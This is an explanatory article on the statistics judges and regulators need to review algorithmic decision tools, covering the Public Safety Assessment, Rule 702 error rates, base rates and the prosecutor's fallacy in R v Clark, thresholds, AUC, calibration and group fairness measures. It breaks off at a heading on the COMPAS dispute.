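# What judges and regulators need to know about machine learning and statistics to oversee algorithmic decisions

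## Algorithmic decisions and the people who review them

An algorithmic decision tool is software whose score, ranking or flag makes or informs a decision about a person. Judges see such scores when they decide whether to release someone before trial. Welfare agencies use these tools to select claims for fraud checks, employers use them to sort applicants, lenders use them to decide on credit, and police forces use them to choose whom to search. Most of the tools are statistical. Their developers collected records of past cases, looked for features associated with a certain outcome, and used those features to calculate a number for the next case.

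People can often challenge an algorithmic decision that goes against them, but the judge or regulator who reviews the challenge is seldom a statistician. How much statistics these reviewers need is disputed, and it is hard to assess without knowing how the algorithms are developed.

### A pretrial risk score from end to end

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good example because anyone can look up its scoring. It estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court, or to be arrested again, while awaiting trial. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, and many counties elsewhere use it too, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that supplies courts with guides and training for the tool.

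A factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019) describes how two researchers, Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp, developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from past cases. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, hired them. They started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 US jurisdictions, dated October 2001 to December 2011, and used about 750,000 of them. They left out incomplete records and the records of people who stayed in jail, since someone in jail cannot miss a court date and so has no outcome to learn from. The PSA's figures therefore describe the people whom judges in those years chose to release, and nobody observed what the others would have done.

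The researchers also had to define a bad outcome. APPR's *How the PSA Works* counts a missed hearing as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, and it counts an arrest by citation or summons as a new arrest. Both outcomes are proxies, measured quantities that stand in for something else. Arrest stands in for crime, though police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones. The Stanford factsheet calls this outcome "new criminal activity", but APPR now uses the more accurate term "new criminal arrest".

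The researchers then narrowed hundreds of possible inputs to the nine that predicted best across jurisdictions, all of them about age, the current case or the criminal record. They dropped factors that required an interview because those factors did not improve the predictions.

They then fitted a model, which is a formula whose numbers a computer adjusts until it matches the past cases as closely as it can. Theirs was a logistic regression:

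log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x records a factor (1 if present, 0 if absent), and each b is a weight the computer finds. The odds are p / (1 − p). Raising the constant e to the power b gives the odds ratio, the number by which the odds multiply when the factor is present. If 20% of a group miss court, the odds of missing court are 1 to 4. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. Lowenkamp told the Stanford team that the developers based the PSA's points on these odds ratios and rounded them to make scoring easier and help the tool work in new places.

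In the version printed in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the failure-to-appear score is based on a sum of points. A pending charge, a prior conviction and a missed court date more than two years ago each add 1 point. One missed date in the past two years adds 2, and two or more add 4. A second table converts the total, from 0 to 7, into a score from 1 to 6. So a man with a pending charge, an old conviction and one missed hearing last year has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, and his score is 4. In the original data, 31% of released defendants with that score failed to appear, compared with 10% at the lowest score and 40% at the highest.

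What should happen to him is a separate question, which each jurisdiction addresses by drawing up a release conditions matrix, a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision. Thresholds, the scores at or above which officials treat a person differently, separate the levels, and choosing them is a policy decision. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves the choice to a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others, and warns that the team will not at first know how local people with each score behave.

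Teams assign different release levels to the same scores. A person with a failure-to-appear score of 2 and a new-arrest score of 4 gets Level 1, the lightest, in the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from Calaveras County, California. The same person gets Level 2 in the *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, even though Boone County's document says 78% of people with that arrest score are likely to stay arrest-free, against 68% in the Calaveras document. Under a matrix from the City of New Orleans, people at the top risk level go to a detention hearing, and anyone with a violence flag moves up one level. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* advises against both practices.

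Last comes the official. A judge reads the scores alongside the police report and the lawyers' arguments, and may depart from the matrix.

### Training, validation and test data

A model nearly always looks good on the cases it was trained on, because training fits its weights to those cases, including their chance patterns. Engineers therefore divide their data into three sets, as Baker and Hobart (2025) explain in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the US federal judiciary's manual on scientific evidence. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to compare versions and adjust settings, and use the test data only at the end, to measure how well the finished model performs. If they keep using the test data to improve the model, that data in effect becomes training data.

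Baker and Hobart also warn of leakage, in which cases from the training set turn up in the test set and make the model look better than it is. Someone arrested twice could easily appear in both. Keeping the sets separate prevents this, but they add that nobody may be able to trace the data's origins as lawyers trace a chain of custody.

"Validation" can also mean testing a tool on data that played no part in building it, which is the sense lawyers usually encounter. Local validation means testing it on the population where officials will use it. California's statutory version, quoted in Sacramento County Probation (2022), covers a pretrial tool's accuracy and reliability and any disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. A vendor who calls a product "validated" may mean only that its engineers tuned it on a second batch of the same records.

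The PSA's developers calculated a first set of accuracy figures on the training data, according to Stanford Law School, and then tested the tool on historical data from one state and one major city. APPR reports that the validation dataset had over 500,000 cases and that the tool has since predicted well in many jurisdictions. However, Joy (2023), in *Retrospective Study for the Use of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment*, tested the PSA on people arraigned on felony charges in Vermont in 2016 and 2017, found that it could not accurately predict any of its three outcomes there, and recommended against adopting it. The records may have been part of the problem. Official data showed that 11% failed to appear, but Joy thought the real number was probably higher.

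### Checklists, learned models and language models

The PSA is a points-based checklist. Its factors and weights are public and fixed, so a defence lawyer can recalculate a score on paper. Errors still occur, mostly in the criminal records used for scoring or the software that adds up the points. Arnold Ventures requires courts to automate the scoring, and a court that builds its own software must first run it through 200 test scenarios.

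A machine-learned model uses the computer's fitted formula directly, and that formula may combine far more inputs in ways that no one can work out by hand. The distinction is not sharp, since logistic regression is itself a simple form of machine learning. The PSA's developers rounded its result and kept it fixed. In more elaborate models, called neural networks, even the engineers may be unable to tell which input drove a given score. Developers may also retrain a model after its release, so a finding about last year's version may not hold for this year's.

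Such a model's decisions depend heavily on its labels, the recorded answers it learns from. A lender could train a model on records of which past applicants repaid or which ones its loan officers approved. Baker and Hobart relay the advice to prefer true outcomes, such as repayment. A model trained on approvals will reproduce the loan officers' judgment, including their prejudices.

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on vast quantities of text to predict how a passage continues. An employer can then give it a job description and a pile of applications and ask for a ranking. The ranking isn't based on a file of past hires with known results unless the employer or a vendor adds one. A reviewer may find no list of factors to inspect and no weights that can be interpreted in terms of the job, and the ranking can change with the wording of the request.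 Baker and Hobart caution that these models produce false statements and repeat biases from the internet. Their examples stop at GPT-4, a model from March 2023, so the details are dated, but someone still has to run such a screener on test applications and count the results to learn how it behaves.

### Four positions of review

*AI for Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2021) sorts judges' dealings with AI into three roles: gatekeepers of evidence, guardians of the constitution, and consumers of AI themselves. There are four positions if we include regulators and sort by what the reviewer has to decide.

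A judge may have to decide whether a tool's output is admissible, on its own or through an expert who relies on it. The judge must find that the method is reliable enough for the jury or court to hear its output, but need not find that the output is correct in this case. The technical question is how often the method is wrong on cases like this one.

A court may be asked to review a public body's decision when someone has lost a benefit, or has received a sentence after the sentencing court saw a risk score, as in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether the body had authority to act as it did, what process it owed and whether it followed that process, and whether the use fits constitutional values. Statistics are relevant to the second and third questions. The court needs to know whether anyone tested the tool for this purpose and on this population,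 who set the threshold, and whether the person affected could see and correct the inputs.

When a claimant argues that a tool discriminates against a group, the court has to decide which statistic to compare. It could compare the share of each group that the tool selects or the share that it wrongly flags, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Deleting ethnicity from the data achieves little if postcode remains as a proxy for it. Baker and Hobart give the less obvious example of a hiring tool that records whether applicants have social media accounts, which can reveal their age.

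A regulator who supervises a market usually examines a type of product rather than a single decision about one claimant. The regulator must decide what test every product of that type has to pass, whose data to use, and how often to repeat the test, since accuracy can decline once new cases stop resembling the training data. The European Union prohibits some uses of AI and requires testing for others that it classes as high-risk.

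A bail judge who is given a PSA score uses the tool and so is in none of these positions, but most of the same questions arise.

### Daubert, Rule 702 and the error rate

Admissibility has the most developed law of the four, at least in the United States, and through it a statistical term became a legal one. From 1923 the leading test was that of *Frye v. United States*: a scientific method had to have gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court dropped that test for the federal courts and told trial judges to assess the method themselves. It gave them a list of things to consider, now known as the Daubert factors:

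- whether anyone can test the technique, or has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control its use;
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it.

The Court did not mean the list to be complete or binding. In 1999, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, it extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert. Not all states followed *Daubert*. *Admitting Doubt* (2010), a note in the Harvard Law Review, reported that as of 2009, 25 states used *Daubert* or something similar, 15 states and the District of Columbia kept *Frye*, and the other ten had mixtures or tests of their own.

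Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets out this duty. Since 2000 it has required expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Many judges nonetheless left weak data or misapplied methods for the jury to weigh. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the rules committee's reporter, describes the committee's response. The amended rule took effect on 1 December 2023 and is printed with its notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). The party offering the expert must now show the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets each requirement. The expert's opinion must also stay within what the method can support.

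The second change grew out of worries about forensic science. At a symposium in 2017, the reporter concluded that nearly all forensic disciplines were subjective and gave no indication of their error rates. In its note, the committee therefore advises judges ruling on forensic testimony to obtain, where possible, an estimate of the method's known or potential error rate.

A party may thus have to produce an error rate, and a judge has to decide how much weight to give it. Neither the Court nor the committee defined the term, and for a scoring tool it has no single meaning, because the errors depend on the decision as much as on the tool. Among released defendants with the PSA's top new-arrest score, 55% went on to a recorded new offence and 45% did not. As an estimate of risk, the score was about right for all of them. But if a judge had jailed everyone with that score to prevent new offences,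 by the same figures 45 in every 100 of those decisions would have been mistakes.

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, but the federal evidence rules do not apply at bail or sentencing hearings, so a federal judge can receive a risk score there without any Daubert inquiry. A proposed Rule 707 is meant to address a different gap, which arises when a party offers machine output at trial without an expert to explain it.

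### Understanding, good questions or experts

Frye and Daubert reflect different views of how well judges can evaluate science. Under Frye, the judge defers to scientists, while Daubert has the judge tell good science from bad, which seems to require some understanding of the science.

Baker and Hobart think judges need to know less. They write that judges need not be coders but "need to know good questions to ask", and that an expert can deal with the datasets if a case depends on them. They argue, reasonably, that the technology changes faster than any judge could learn it, while a question such as "was it tested on people like these?" stays useful. *Admitting Doubt* goes further and proposes that judges stop screening for reliability and instruct jurors on it instead. The rules committee took nearly the opposite view in 2023. In its note, it called the judge's screening essential because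 jurors may lack the knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods, which assumes that judges have that knowledge or can get it.

Asking good questions helps only if someone can evaluate the answers. If a Vermont judge had asked whether the PSA had been validated, the correct answer would have been yes, on more than 500,000 cases. The judge would need to know some statistics to see why that might not be enough for Vermont. An expert could point it out, but the other side may bring an expert who disagrees, and a judge who cannot follow either of them must rely on their credentials and manner. Researchers can measure how often judges and regulators end up in that situation and test whether training or a neutral expert helps.

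## Error rates, base rates and thresholds

A tool that flags people can err by flagging someone it should have left alone or by missing someone it should have flagged. A single "error rate" combines these two kinds of mistake, and a vendor who reports them separately still has to choose what to divide each by.

A welfare agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its tool flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

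### The two-by-two table

There are 100 fraudulent claims and 9,900 honest ones. The tool flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and 495 (5%) of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives, TP) | 495 (false positives, FP) | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 9,405 (true negatives, TN) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the usual rates come from these four counts. They differ mostly in the total that goes underneath.

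| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all claims that are fraudulent | (TP + FN) / all | 1% |
| Selection rate: share of all claims that the tool flags | (TP + FP) / all | 5.85% |
| Sensitivity: share of fraudulent claims that the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| False negative rate: share of fraudulent claims that it misses | FN / (TP + FN) | 10% |
| Specificity: share of honest claims that it leaves alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% |
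| False positive rate: share of honest claims that it flags | FP / (TN + FP) | 5% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | TP / (TP + FP) | 15.4% |
| Negative predictive value: share of unflagged claims that are honest | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.9% |
| Accuracy: share of all claims that it classifies correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 94.95% |

Engineers often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". People most often confuse the false positive rate with the positive predictive value. The false positive rate is the 495 honest claimants whom the tool flagged divided by all honest claimants, whereas the positive predictive value depends on their share of everyone flagged. The tool flags only one honest claimant in 20, yet about 85% of the people it flags are honest.

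### Why "95% accurate" answers no legal question

The agency's vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as 95% accurate. An official who flagged nobody would be 99% accurate, because they would be right about the 9,900 honest claims and wrong about only the 100 fraudulent ones. In *On the Road to Reducing Information Asymmetries from Black-Box Evidence*, a set of slides for lawyers, Kohli (2021) illustrates this by comparing two models on the same 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. A model that finds half of the positives and wrongly flags 50 other people is 90% accurate, and so is a model that never flags anyone.

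When the outcome is rare, accuracy is close to specificity, because nearly all the cases are negatives. Accuracy also combines mistakes that matter to different people, who can't work out the figures they need from "95% accurate" alone. If the agency has stopped someone's payments because of a flag, the court hearing the appeal needs the positive predictive value. An auditor who wants to know how much fraud gets through needs the false negative rate. A group that says the tool burdens honest claimants needs the false positive rate, probably broken down by ethnicity or sex.

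*Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), the statistics chapter of the US judges' manual on scientific evidence, describes a real case in which the maker of a home pregnancy test advertised it as 99.5% accurate. The test had made only one error in 200 tests, but 198 of the 200 women were pregnant. Because only two of the women were not pregnant, the company knew almost nothing about how often the test would give a positive result for a woman who was not pregnant.

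Measured accuracy also depends on how the tester counts cases that get no answer. Kaye and Stern describe a small study in which firearms examiners compared pairs of spent cartridge cases. The examiners reached a definite conclusion on 75 pairs, all correctly, and reported "inconclusive" on another 157, each from two different guns. Their accuracy is 100% if the inconclusive pairs are left out and 32% if those pairs count as failures. Scientists still disagree about which figure is fairer, since some treat every inconclusive as an error and others say that "I cannot tell" is neither right nor wrong. The same problem arises with software that declines to score some claims and sends them to a caseworker.

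Medical statisticians have largely abandoned accuracy as a measure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) advises against it because, at the thresholds doctors use, a wrong model can have higher accuracy than the correct one.

### Base rates

Suppose the agency moves the same tool to a type of benefit where 10% of claims are fraudulent, and its sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. Of 10,000 claims, it catches 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 honest ones, so two-thirds of its flags are correct. If only one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, it catches 9 of the 10 fraudulent ones and wrongly flags about 500 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

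There is a shortcut for this calculation. Divide the sensitivity by the false positive rate to get the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the tool flags a fraudulent claim than an honest one. Here it is 90 / 5 = 18. Then, in the form of Bayes' rule that Kaye and Stern give,

odds after the flag = likelihood ratio × odds before the flag

The odds of fraud are 1 to 99 before the flag and 18 to 99 after it. Odds of 18 to 99 are a probability of 18 / 117, or 15.4% again. The tool would need a likelihood ratio of 99 for half of its flags to be correct at this base rate.

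Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies the formula to pretrial scores. In most US jurisdictions, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" flag needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. Arrest for any offence is much more common, at 20% to 30%. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a flag is right 57% of the time if the base rate is 25%, but only 11% of the time if it is 3%. A court that relied on a violence flag with 11% accuracy would detain about nine people for each one who would have gone on to a violent arrest. Pollanen calls this figure the number needed to detain, and it equals 1 divided by the positive predictive value. Many published evaluations report results for the more common outcomes, so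 a judge could easily overestimate how often a violence flag is right.

Pollanen accepts that nothing in the law requires a flag to be right half the time, and offers the 50% mark only as an analogy with the civil standard of proof. How high the value needs to be depends on what the flag is used for. A claim flagged by the benefits tool is about 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random, so the flag is a good reason to ask for a payslip, but it is a poor reason to stop someone's rent money.

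### The prosecutor's fallacy and R v Clark

The probability that an honest claimant is flagged is 5%, but the probability that a flagged claimant is honest is 84.6%. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The agency's lawyer would commit it by telling a tribunal, "The tool flags only 5% of honest claimants, so there is a 95% chance that this claimant is a fraudster." The tribunal needs the 84.6% figure, because it is deciding about a claimant who has already been flagged.

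This error also occurs outside court. The University of Dundee's *Probabilities for propositions* gives a medical example, in which doctors who misread a positive test in this way would treat many people who do not have the disease. In court, the error often involves a trace left at a crime scene. In an Open University exercise, a suspect has the same blood type as the culprit, a type found in one person in 100, and 10,000 people had the opportunity to commit the crime. About 100 of them will have that blood type, so on this evidence alone the chance that the suspect is the culprit is about 1%.

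In the best-known case, an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, in November 1999 of murdering her sons Christopher and Harry, who had died suddenly at 11 and 8 weeks old. Lord Justice Kay (2003) recounts in *Clark, R v* that Professor Meadow, a medical expert called by the prosecution, used a forthcoming study of sudden infant deaths. The study estimated the risk of a cot death at 1 in 8,543 for families with none of three risk factors, related to the mother's age, smoking in the household and the lack of a wage earner. For two cot deaths, Meadow told the jury, "you have to multiply 1 in 8,543 times 1 in 8,543", which gives about 1 in 73 million. He said this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years, and compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National four years in a row.

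The calculation contained two separate mistakes. The first was the multiplication, which is valid only if a family that has had one cot death is no more likely than any other to have another. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) publicly objected that there were strong reasons to think otherwise, since unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. The study included a warning that its figures did not allow for such factors, but the jury saw only its table. Lord Justice Kay noticed a more practical sign of error. Clark had received counselling under a programme for parents who had already lost a baby to cot death, and the programme would have been a waste of effort if a second death really were a 1 in 73 million event.

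The other mistake would have remained even if the figure had been right. Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. At best it was the chance, before any death had occurred, that a family like the Clarks would suffer two cot deaths. But two babies had died, and the jury had to compare cot death with murder as explanations. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) pointed out that two murders might well be even rarer than two cot deaths. If, for illustration, two cot deaths happened in one family in 73 million and two murders in one family in 146 million, two-thirds of the families to whom one or the other had happened would be innocent.

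Clark's first appeal failed in October 2000. The judges agreed that the figure did not help to decide whether the deaths were natural, but they thought the other evidence against her was overwhelming. They also saw nothing wrong with the failure to warn the jury about the fallacy. The mathematician Ray Hill disagreed because, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million*, "it is a trap into which intelligent people often fall."

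The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results suggesting that Harry might have died of an infection. The judges heard only brief argument about the statistics, but said that on full argument these would "in all probability" have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal. The trial judge had told the jury that courts do not convict people on statistics, but the appeal judges suspected that the figure had a major effect.

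### Moving the threshold

The benefits tool's error rates depend on where the agency sets the threshold. Suppose the rates used so far come from a medium threshold, and the agency also tries a high and a low threshold on the same 10,000 claims.

| Threshold | Fraud caught | Fraud missed | Honest claims flagged | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 99 | 37.7% | 98.6% |
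| Medium | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15.4% | 94.95% |
| Low | 97 | 3 | 1,980 | 4.7% | 80.2% |

Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but flags more honest people, and raising it does the reverse. With a given set of scores, the agency cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. Kohli tells lawyers that moving the threshold does not make the technology "any smarter or dumber".

In the table, lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 30 more frauds and flags 396 more honest claimants, about 13 for each extra fraud caught. Lowering it from medium to low catches another 7 frauds and flags 1,485 more honest claimants, about 212 for each. A statistician can't determine which of these trade-offs is acceptable. Lau and Biedermann, in *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors*, separate evaluating the evidence from deciding what to do about it, and argue that any rule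 for deciding includes value judgments. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, asks whether a 35% risk of reoffending should count as high, and whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold than others. If an agency uses a vendor's default threshold, the vendor has answered such questions for it, perhaps without anyone at the agency noticing.

The table also shows why a tool's average performance may be a poor guide to one person's case. At the medium threshold, 15.4% of flagged claims are fraudulent, but the rate is 38% among the 159 that would also pass the high threshold and 7% among the other 426. A claimant who has just crossed the medium threshold can fairly complain if the agency cites the 15.4% figure against her. Lau and Biedermann suggest that courts go further and ask for the past cases most similar to the one in dispute, much as lawyers look for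 precedents, though they don't claim that this settles everything.

### What the area under the curve measures

Researchers who validate a tool often summarise its performance across all possible thresholds in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). They plot the tool's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. For a fraud-detection tool, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. A tool that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly has an AUC of 1.

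*Man and machine* cites a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, which found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. An instrument with an AUC of 0.70 has a 70% chance of scoring a randomly chosen defendant who went on to have the outcome higher than one who did not, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Another review, of nine instruments used in sentencing, found values from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. The range narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

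The AUC does not depend on the base rate or on the threshold that officials use. Joining the three thresholds in the table above with straight lines gives the benefits tool an AUC of about 0.96, far better than any of those instruments, but most of its flags at the medium threshold are wrong. Pollanen complains that the major validation studies of pretrial tools typically report AUC and rarely give the positive predictive value at the thresholds in use. Rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies better does not help either. Pollanen proves that the likelihood ratio at each threshold stays the same as long as everyone stays in the same order.

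*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) defends AUC against an earlier critique, arguing that people use many other measures just as carelessly and that accuracy has serious base-rate problems. The medical guidance that rejects accuracy also recommends AUC for judging how well a model separates cases. AUC can help a regulator choose between two products, because the one that ranks cases better will usually allow a better trade-off between the errors. But a judge deciding what to make of one flag needs the counts at the threshold that produced it.

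### Searching a database

Face recognition software compares two images, calculates a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. For an officer checking one traveller against one passport photograph, that is a very low risk. But when police search for an unknown suspect in a database of a million faces, the software makes a million comparisons:

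expected false matches = number of comparisons × false match rate = 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, the police have about 11 matches, ten of them innocent people. With nothing else to go on, the chance that any one of them is the culprit is 1 in 11, or 9%. If the culprit isn't in the database, the software will almost certainly still produce matches, all of them innocent people. A prosecutor who told the jury that the software had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching an innocent man would repeat the fallacy from the Clark case, because the police found the defendant by giving the software a million chances to make that mistake.

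Showing only the best match doesn't solve the problem, because the highest score may belong to a lookalike. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software more likely to miss the real culprit. Evidence that the police did not get from the search usually helps most. For example, a phone record that places one of the 11 near the scene multiplies the odds that he is the culprit. If a witness picks him out from photographs, that adds less than it seems to, because the software selected him for looking like the culprit.

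The number of false matches also grows with the number of searches. A force that runs 100 such searches a day should expect about 1,000 false matches a day, even though the advertised error rate stays the same.

### How many tests lie behind the figure

The error rates so far were assumed to be known, but in practice someone has to estimate them from a limited number of tests, and luck affects the result. Suppose a tool makes no errors in 50 tests. If its true error rate were 6%, it would get each test right with probability 0.94, and all 50 with probability 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. By the usual convention, statisticians reject only those error rates that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time, which here means rates above 5.8%. The 50 tests therefore support a claim that the error rate is no higher than about 6%, but not a claim that it is zero.

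Kaye and Stern do the same calculation for the firearms examiners, who made no false matches in 45 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, and get an upper limit of 6.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free tests gives approximately the same limit. Showing that an error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 error-free tests, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. For the pregnancy test, where two of the women were not pregnant, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 78%.

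These ranges are confidence intervals. When there are plenty of errors, a 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, where the standard error of a proportion p from n tests is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the agency had tested its tool on 10,000 claims and got the counts in the first table, the false positive rate would be estimated from 9,900 honest claims, giving a narrow interval of 4.6% to 5.4%. But even a large test set may contain very few frauds. The sensitivity would be estimated from only 100 fraudulent claims, and its interval would run from 84% to 96%. With 500 claims, the agency could expect about five frauds, and a tool that caught all five could still miss as many as 45% of frauds in the long run.

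Courts have misread these intervals. In 2018 a federal court in California wrote that a 95% confidence interval is 95% likely to contain the true value, which Kaye and Stern call misleading. The 95% means that if researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The difference seldom changes a ruling. In 1989 a federal appeals court made the more serious mistake of thinking that the interval also allows for bias, when it allows only for chance. If investigators wrongly recorded some honest claimants as fraudsters, or the test claims came from a different kind of population, a larger sample will give a narrower interval around the wrong number.

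### Questions to ask about a reported error rate

Kaye and Stern advise asking for the numbers behind any percentage. For an algorithmic decision tool, a reviewer could put these questions to the vendor or the agency:

- What are the four counts in the two-by-two table? A party that has tested its tool has them, and every rate can be checked against them.
- Which total did you divide by? "A 5% error rate" could mean 5% of all claims, of honest claims or of flagged claims.
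- How did you find out the truth about the cases the tool did not flag? If investigators opened only flagged files, nobody has counted the frauds it missed, and the false negative rate is a guess.
- What did you do with cases that the tool could not score or that ended without a clear answer?
- At what threshold did you measure the rate, is it the one in use now, and who chose it?
- How common was the outcome in the test data, and how common is it among the people the tool now scores? Developers often add extra fraud cases to a test set so that there are enough to study, and the positive predictive value from such a test will be too high for ordinary use.
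- How many people with the outcome, and how many without it, did you test, and what is the confidence interval for each rate?
- How many comparisons did the software make before it produced this match?
- Of the people flagged at this threshold, how many turn out to have the outcome, and what happens to the others while they wait to be cleared?

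## Calibration and the fairness measures that conflict

A risk score can mislead a judge even if nobody sets a threshold for acting on it. A tool is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies. If a calibrated tool gives several hundred defendants a 30% risk of rearrest, for example, about 30% of them are later rearrested. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration is a property of the scores alone and does not depend on what anyone later decides. A court can therefore check it without knowing how officials use the tool.

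### Checking calibration with bins

Few people get exactly the same score, so an analyst groups them into bins, which are ranges of scores. The analyst then compares the average score in each bin with the share of people in it who had the outcome. A check on 1,000 released defendants might produce these invented figures:

| Range of scores | People | Average score | Arrested again | Observed frequency |
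|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 400 | 10% | 42 | 10.5% |
| 20–40% | 300 | 30% | 87 | 29% |
| 40–60% | 200 | 50% | 104 | 52% |
| 60–80% | 100 | 70% | 58 | 58% |

The first three bins match well. In the last one, the scores imply that police would arrest 70 of the 100 people, but they arrested 58. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 12-point gap. The tool overstates the risk of the people it scores highest, whom a judge is most likely to detain. With only ten people in that bin, the standard error would have been over 14 points, and chance could easily have produced the same gap.

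Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose that half the people in a bin from 0 to 50% have a score of 10% and the other half have 40%, but the true frequencies are 20% and 30%. The average score and the observed frequency are both 25%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated, even though the scores are 10 percentage points too low for the first half and 10 points too high for the second.

### Why a calibrated tool can be useless

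Of the 1,000 defendants in the table, police arrested 291 again. A tool that gave them all a score of 29.1% would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be only 0.5 because it would never rank one person above another. A vendor who reports only that a tool is calibrated has not shown that it can distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

A lender could use calibrated scores to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Suppose half the applicants from one neighbourhood have a 5% chance of default and the other half 35%. The bank gives them all a score of 20%, which is calibrated because it matches their average risk, and refuses anyone above 15%. Half of these applicants would have qualified easily on their own records. If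 most of them belong to a minority, the bank has kept out creditworthy minority borrowers. Its scores are still calibrated for both minority and majority applicants if the two groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole districts. To detect this kind of discrimination, a reviewer has to ask what information the bank left out.

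### Five measures to compare across groups

A fairness measure is a statistic compared across groups. Most are calculated from the two-by-two table, drawn up separately for each group.

| Measure | What has to be the same in each group | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Of all people, the share whom the tool flags | Statistical parity, demographic parity |
| Equal false positive rates | Of people without the outcome, the share whom the tool flags | With the next row: error rate balance, equalised odds |
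| Equal false negative rates | Of people with the outcome, the share whom the tool misses | With the row above: error rate balance, equalised odds |
| Equal positive predictive value | Of people flagged, the share who have the outcome | Predictive parity |
| Calibration within groups | Of people with any given score, the share who have the outcome | Absence of predictive bias |

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven such measures, but the main disputes concern these five.

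Calibration within groups has a strict and a loose version. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use the strict version, under which 30% of the people in each group who score 30% must have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group, even if that rate doesn't match the score. The loose version suits tools such as the PSA, whose scores from 1 to 6 are not probabilities. However, a tool that gave the safest people the highest risk scores could pass it.

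Calibration within groups does not guarantee equal positive predictive values. If a tool flags everyone who scores above 50%, the people it flags may mostly score near 55% in one group and near 80% in another. All the scores can be accurate, but a flag will be right much more often in the second group.

### The COMPAS dispute

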